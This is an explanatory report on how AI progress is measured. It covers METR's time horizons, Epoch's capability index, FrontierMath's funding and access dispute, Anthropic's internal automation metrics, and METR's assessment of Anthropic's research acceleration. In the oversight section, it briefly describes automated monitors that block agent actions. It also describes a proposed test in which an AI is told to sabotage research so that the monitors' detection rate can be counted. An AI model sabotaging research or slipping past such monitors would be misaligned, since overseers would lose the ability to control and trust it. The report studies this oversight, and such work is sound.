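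OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Ramez Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the popular charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's tasks differ in kind from METR's and OpenAI made its own estimates. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks had also doubled since March, which supports the charts' picture of rapid progress. Naam's case is strongest against people who extend METR's trend line beyond its data, often by using Epoch's index to guess the horizons of models that METR has not measured.

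### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index deals with saturation by combining old and new benchmarks. Early models took tests that are now trivial and would have scored zero on the tests recent models take. As long as some models have taken both kinds of test, a statistical fit can link the early models to the recent ones. Arena's ranking links models in a similar way.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, sets out the method. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

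score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once, so a high score on a hard benchmark raises a model's rating more than a high score on an easy one. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

On this scale, the best score rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one acceleration, in 2024, followed by fairly steady growth.

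A point on Epoch's index has no meaning outside the index, unlike an hour of work. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep every model in the same order but would change the apparent rate of progress. The same caution applies to Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on this version, Anthropic's models have improved at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025.

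Epoch runs some of the underlying tests itself and collects other scores from benchmark leaderboards and developers' own reports. It can calculate the index without a company's permission, so the index is the easiest of these measures to maintain. However, faults in the collected scores also affect the index. If a company publishes only its best results, or uses a harness that suits its model, those scores still count as evidence of capability in the fit. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of one bad score, but not of a practice that distorts most of a company's scores. Epoch can guard against this by running more of the tests itself, which costs money.

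### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written new, unpublished problems whose answers a computer could check, and no model solved more than 2% of them. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest problems for at least several years. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored about 25%.

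That same day, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch wrote on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

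Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start.

A company can benefit from having test questions without training on them. As with private testing on Arena, it can use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide which skills to train. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems, and OpenAI said the released model differed from the one it had tested in December. The gap does not show that OpenAI misused the problems, but it does show why the December score needed an independent check, which came four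 months later.

Withheld problems are a more direct check, because a model that has benefited from access should do better on the problems its developer has seen. Epoch withheld 20 problems from OpenAI when it built Tier 4, a harder set released in July 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. The samples are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but the result gives no sign that access inflated the score.

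Scores on FrontierMath rose quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best result on the main set was about 10% at the beginning of 2025 and 25% by that autumn. When Tier 4 launched, the best model solved about 5% of its problems.

In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Where the official answer was wrong, a correct solution would have counted as a failure, so some earlier scores may have been too low. Keeping the problems secret had protected them from contamination, but fewer people could check them for mistakes than could check SWE-bench's public problems.

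GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September, solving 42 of its 43 problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrected set had lasted less than three months, compared with 14 months from release for the original Tier 4.

### What the tests need from developers and what they cost to replace

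METR can test a released model much as an ordinary customer would, but its access to unreleased ones depends on company policies, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes. METR receives free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and gets most of its funding from private philanthropies. A developer gave money to FrontierMath and received most of its questions. Keeping the questions secret also depends on every company whose model is tested, because when a model runs on a company's own servers, the company receives every question put to it.

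Epoch's index is the least dependent on permission, but it needs somebody to keep making difficult benchmarks. Without new ones, the best models will approach full marks on the old ones and the index will no longer distinguish between them.

Philanthropy can probably pay for running these tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main workstreams could use around $5 million in 2026, far less than the cost of developing a leading model. Replacing the tests is harder to fund, because the work grows as models become more capable. The 2025 report said frontier models could already do many of METR's original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. METR then more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

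The cost of timing people on tasks could rise fast. In a separate study, METR assumed that skilled labour costs $150 an hour. At that rate, paying three people to attempt each of 100 tasks lasting 30 hours would cost roughly $1.35 million. If horizons double every 131 days, the tasks would have to be about seven times as long a year later. Timing them would then cost more than $9 million, nearly twice what METR sought for all its work on capabilities in 2026, and each attempt would take more than five weeks of full-time work. METR can save money by estimating task lengths, as it already does for most long tasks, but that makes the horizons less certain.

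METR is also trying a measure that does not need ever longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where volunteers had already recorded 82 improvements. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

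This method replaces the pass mark with a continuous scale, and the volunteers' past work supplies the human comparison at little cost. But METR needs a project with a good public record of human progress, and the computing bill grows with the budgets it wants to test. Foundations usually make grants for a fixed period, while a trend measure is useful only if somebody keeps replacing its tests. Philanthropy has been enough to create these measures, but it is a weak basis for a series that governments want to rely on every year. Developers could easily cover the shortfall, but FrontierMath shows that they may want the questions or control over publication in return. Public money would avoid this problem if the agency paying did not make the same demands.

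## Anthropic's own figures on how much AI speeds up its research

Developers increasingly use AI systems to develop new ones, which is known as research automation. If this makes research faster, the trends that METR and Epoch track could steepen with little warning. Public benchmarks can't show whether automation is speeding up research, because they measure what a model can do on set tasks, not how much its developer relies on it or how much sooner the next model arrives. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives this limitation as the reason for publishing figures from inside the company.

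Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe the gap in more detail in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Four of the paper's five authors worked at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The paper points out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing between them. Benchmarks also set clear goals and test a model on its own, while real research has vague goals and usually combines AI with people. A model could therefore score very well and save its developer little time, or score poorly and still greatly help the people using it.

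The paper proposes 14 metrics. Five come from experiments, such as comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Two come from staff surveys, three from records of daily work, and four from facts about the organisation. One of the last four is the capital share, the percentage of AI research and development spending that goes to computing. It should rise if AI takes over work from researchers, though it would also rise if a company trained larger models. Chan and colleagues don't expect any single metric to be enough. They would worry most about combinations, such as more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions together with more defects in the work AI produces.

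| Who | What they should do | Metrics to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Track how far automation has gone, how it affects oversight, and whether safety research benefits as much as other research | Headcount, use of computing power, capital share, staff surveys, lists of what AI may do without approval |
| Governments | Set up confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals | AI use in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, use of computing power, capital share |
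| Third parties | Make estimates from public sources, and build tools and surveys for others to use | Headcount, use of computing power, time-tracking software |

Under this plan, companies would do most of the measuring, because they hold most of the data. Governments would mainly receive figures, and the paper suggests only two metrics that outsiders could start estimating from public sources.

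### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. The paper covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), and how the company divides its computing power.

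Anthropic created an R&D Automation Index using a scale that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying a problem to deploying the solution. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

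Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, the level at which Claude leads, so roughly two-thirds must have been at AL3. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5. A Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the 26% and then says that Claude also collaborates on about 90% of the work, as if the 90% did not include the 26%.

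To produce the index, Anthropic had its own models rate the company's internal work records, including documents and messages on the workplace chat service Slack. This method can cover far more work than people could review, but it may exaggerate Claude's share because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI systems leave more extensive logs than people do. A researcher who spends an afternoon thinking may leave one message, while an agent records every step. The rating also depends on distinguishing close direction from supervision, which a model may judge differently from the people involved.

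According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. To check Claude's ratings, people could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing how Claude rated them. To check the trend, the same version of Claude would need to rate the records from both February and August. Otherwise, the ratings could change because a different version rates more generously, even if the work hasn't changed.

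Claude's share of the work can grow without people leading any less of it. If Anthropic's staff still lead 100 units of work and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share is 26%. This probably happened to some extent, because Anthropic says staff use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have left undone. Its example is more than 800 software fixes in April 2026, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Such work can be valuable, but it doesn't necessarily speed up development of the next model.

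Other developers could apply the scale to their own records, and Anthropic wants them to publish comparable figures. Outsiders could use the scale to study other organisations, but they couldn't repeat Anthropic's calculation without its records, which contain private conversations and commercial secrets. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who are meant to monitor these metrics with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

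### Oversight and computing power

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on research and engineering on the busiest of Anthropic's internal platforms. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of these reached a person.

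A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses a lot. Chan and colleagues propose an experiment that would help distinguish the two. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a test environment and count how often its monitors caught the attempt. Outsiders could learn more from that detection rate than from the number of blocked actions, even if the company kept its attack methods secret.

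According to Anthropic, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. BusinessToday reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and calls computing power an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

Anthropic also argues that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Outsiders can estimate the total from chip purchases and data centres' electricity use, but the division between safety and other work is much harder to verify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as safety research or as product development. An outsider would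 need to see the company's records and its rules for classifying the work.

The safety share also doesn't measure the shift that interested Chan and colleagues. They expected automation to move computing power towards running models inside the company, since AI systems that do research need computing power to work. A company could double its safety share without automating anything. The capital share and the number of researchers, neither of which is among Anthropic's three measurements, would be better indicators of automation. They come from accounts and payrolls, which auditors already know how to check.

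### Code written by Claude and output reported by staff

Some of Anthropic's other figures are more striking than the 26%. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

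These two figures are hard to reconcile. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. People who hand most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to be writing more code themselves than before. Claude's true share may be well above 80%, or the count may credit people with code that AI helped them write.

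The share of code that Claude writes can also be much higher than the share of work that it leads. An engineer who tells Claude exactly what to do at each step may merge code written entirely by Claude, but the work would still be at AL3.

Comparisons between companies are even harder. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. This doesn't show that Google is behind Anthropic, because new code may not be the same as merged code, and companies may differ on how much a human can edit code before it no longer counts as "AI-generated". OpenAI's figures are for how often its agents complete research tasks, which can rise even if researchers don't give the agents more of their work.

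Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's judgment. It chose 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had made a poor decision. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. The best Claude model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This may show that Claude is improving, if the judge was fair, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately selected their poor decisions.

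In a simpler test, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. The code must still pass the same checks, and the result is how much faster it runs. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. If Anthropic released the starting code, outsiders could repeat the test on any model they could use. However, the test covers only a narrow part of research with an unusually clear goal.

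Anthropic's broadest evidence is a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question referred to the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which helps exclude the extra work that AI makes possible. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

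### METR's trials with software developers

People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

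The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The mistake in the developers' estimates is more relevant to Anthropic's poll. Someone who watches an AI write a page of code in seconds may remember the typing it saved better than the time they spent writing instructions, waiting and correcting the result.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on a random half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the trial for this reason, so it probably missed much of the work on which AI helped most. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought AI was probably saving developers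 more time than these estimates indicated and decided to change the trial's design.

Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it replaced its poll with a trial. Its researchers would have to do some of their work without AI, to the company's disadvantage. The poll instead asks them to imagine working without AI, which some may no longer find easy. *When AI builds itself* quotes one employee who had not personally written any code for about five months.

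The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much such errors matter. Developers thought tasks took 80% of the usual time when they took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold estimate by 1.5 would still leave a large gain, about 2.7 times, though there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with much better tools. Anthropic's models would not necessarily improve 2.7 times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and compete for computing power.

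### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic had already used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. A company benefits from a high survey estimate when it wants to show that its model is useful, and from a low one when it wants to show that the model is safe. Self-reported figures therefore don't err in one predictable direction.

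METR reviewed this part of the report in May 2026, with access to some material that Anthropic had not made public. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

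Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The error was small, but each answer matters in a small survey, and a respondent who skips a question may be unsure rather than opposed. METR found the error by comparing the published summary with the underlying material, which outside readers could not see.

More broadly, METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. If AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner even though people still direct all the work. A survey limited to whether a model can replace researchers would miss this speedup. Anthropic's later index is better suited to detecting it because it has separate levels for collaborating and leading.

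METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many people have used, but it isn't available before release, when a company has to decide whether a model is safe enough.

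METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning. Anthropic agreed to change the report, so METR wrote a second review that anticipated the corrections. METR published both reviews and advised readers to use the original, which preserved a public record of what Anthropic had first claimed. Anthropic issued another risk report in August.

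### The speed-up estimates in system cards

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, without examining how anyone did the work. An acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. At a factor of 1.7, for example, a company makes as much progress in about seven months as it used to make in a year.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Including more recent internal models raised the Haiku estimate to about 1.9. Because the Opus figure is a minimum, the difference between the two cards doesn't by itself show that progress sped up between them.

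This approach avoids the problems of staff surveys and lines of code, but outsiders can't fully repeat it either, because some of the models are unreleased. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its earlier pace. The internal models rule this out. This may partly explain why Epoch's public index has grown fairly steadily since 2024 while Anthropic reports a marked acceleration, though Epoch's trend also covers the whole industry rather than one company.

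The factor matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version defines "dramatic acceleration" by two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI's contribution is the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other resources. A rising capability score can help establish the first condition but not the second, which requires evidence about how Anthropic's staff work.

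In early November 2026, Anthropic said in an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 are so close to 2 that the outcome could depend on which earlier period Anthropic uses for comparison, or on whether it includes one more internal model. Anthropic set the threshold, holds the data and makes the calculation, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides an outside estimate. Mowshowitz gives that estimate as roughly 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

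## METR's assessment inside Anthropic, August to October 2026

METR based its outside estimate on Anthropic's internal records, which its staff studied at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the assessment on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He described it as separate from Anthropic's September pledge to admit embedded evaluators. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published version.

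### The evidence METR could see

The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As in its other work with developers, METR accepted no money but did accept free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best-informed on this kind of measurement, spent a lot of time collecting data, running analyses and commenting on METR's work. An outside group would have struggled to understand the records without their help, but METR also depended on them to know what to ask for.

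A company's models can start improving faster for several reasons, and METR needed different records to tell them apart. Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, could show whether progress had sped up. Training records could show whether Anthropic was using more computing power or had found more efficient methods, and headcounts could show the effect of hiring. To assess AI's own contribution, METR had staff surveys, counts of code, spending on AI agents over time and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. It also conducted about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of this material, which replaces a more detailed description that Anthropic redacted.

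Anthropic declined a few of METR's requests for information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The scores for those models therefore came from Anthropic. If the company had improved its harness or put more effort into elicitation for its newest models, some of the apparent acceleration would reflect better testing. METR could look for this in sample tasks and in figures on how much the agents spent on them, but it couldn't rerun the tests.

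### Benchmark progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, scores rise as much in 12 months as they previously did in about 23 months, or 18 to 34 months across the confidence interval.

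The true uncertainty is wider than this interval. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which affects how much a gain at the top of the scale counts compared with an earlier gain lower down. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, twelve months would bring only as much progress as about 13 months did before.

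The estimate fell to 1.4, just below the interval, when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's other reasons for caution. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work.

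METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR offered this range as a judgment, based partly on evidence that the public can't see, though Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the evaluators just found what they expected to find.

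### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of training compute had been growing for years, so it could explain the acceleration only if that growth had sped up, and METR's data ruled this out.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains part of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* She says METR believes a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks these factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards.

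The argument works better against a single breakthrough, which would raise capabilities once, than against hiring, because a company that keeps adding good researchers could sustain a faster pace for some time. One person at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR had the headcount data and may have had good reason to give hiring less weight, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

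Interviewees gave a plausible account of how AI helps. One researcher said that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, but that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. According to METR, AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Staff polls produced a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence. The polls also measured individual productivity rather than how fast models improve, which may differ because many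 of the extra experiments employees run may find nothing useful.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

AI's share of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires that the pace double and that there be a plausible case that AI caused the doubling. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development by the time it crosses the threshold.

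Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 10 points, it adds 8, so AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to 18 points a year, or 1.8 times the old pace. More generally, if the overall pace is a times the old one and AI's share of the increase is s, AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to 1 + s(a − 1) times the old one. The table shows what this formula gives for some possible values of a and s, and its results are not METR's findings.

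| Overall pace compared with the old one | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2.5 times | 1.75 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

If the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace, Anthropic is below it on METR's central estimates. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase in pace, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one to meet the threshold. AI would have to account for the entire increase if the overall pace had doubled, and for half of it if the pace had tripled.

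If the threshold requires only that the pace has doubled and that AI is plausibly the main cause, the same estimates put Anthropic at or just over it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the threshold this way and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Her reading fits the policy's wording fairly well, since the policy requires only that AI is plausibly the main cause, and most of the increase probably came from AI.

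Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could still depend on the choice of baseline, so METR's warning about a slow earlier period matters. METR compared the present rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was a fifth higher than the one METR used, a factor of 2 would become 1.67.

### What the unreleased models add to the trend

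The unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 also helped METR judge whether progress had jumped once or had permanently sped up.

A one-time jump and a lasting increase in pace look the same at first. After a single jump, later models stay a roughly constant amount above the old trend line, whereas with a faster pace they move further and further above it. Telling the two apart therefore requires scores from later models, and METR had them for three unreleased models that outperformed anything available to the public. According to The Indian Express, their training runs finished in July, between August and September, and between September and October. The new scores made a lasting change look more plausible, though three models are a small sample.

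If a model had not been released to the public, METR placed it on the timeline at the date when it became available to most Anthropic employees. This is a sensible choice for studying research automation, because a model can help build its successor from that day, even if the company never sells it.

Anyone who tracks only public releases sees this progress late. The earliest of the three models was still unreleased in early November, at least three months after it finished training in July. At 1.9 times the old pace, three months bring as much progress as almost six months did before (3 × 1.9 = 5.7). If the delay before release stayed constant, outsiders would see the same trend as the company, only later. But if companies began to hold models back for longer, the public trend would also look flatter than the internal one. A government that relied on the public trend could then conclude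 that progress was slowing when it was speeding up inside the company.

### The August 2026 risk report

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company sets out its evidence about the dangers of its models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

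METR read a more detailed private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about 2 rather than below 2.

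The public statement was consistent with a figure of 1.97, but it made the acceleration seem too low. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic considered it plausible that it had passed the threshold, but readers of the public version didn't know that and could reasonably have thought the company was comfortably below it.

Anthropic has a partial defence. According to Benzinga, the company was comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares present progress with past progress. In the example of 10 and 20 points, subtracting AI's 8 points from the 20 leaves 12, so research is about 1.67 times as fast with AI as without it. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even if METR was right that progress had doubled. But this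 doesn't explain why the public version left out the company's own doubts.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A company that waits until it is sure it has crossed such a threshold loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

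Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had welcomed the August report for revealing much that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. His approval assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst of it without saying so. Outside readers could not test that assumption, and METR could only because it had both the public and private versions. In February, METR could check Anthropic's conclusion against its own tests and public experience with a released model, but in August the most relevant evidence was in the private version.

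### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The public version includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

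METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The cuts also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Because METR has the right to describe the gaps, readers can tell whether a conclusion has hidden support or none. They can't judge how strong that support is, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". This reliance matters more because other experts might have reached different conclusions from the same data. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it.

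METR's view of the future is especially hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Forecasts that extend the recent trend depend on the absence of such bottlenecks. Benjamin Todd, for example, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Outsiders can check his extrapolation, but not whether a shortage of computing power or data is likely to interrupt the trend.

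McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but wrote that the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

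His argument is reasonable for details such as training methods, which a rival could copy. It is harder to see how a more precise estimate of the overall acceleration would help anyone build a better model. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. Anthropic decided what to redact, and it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. A finding that its research had sped up could attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it isn't clear which way the company's interests would have influenced the redactions.

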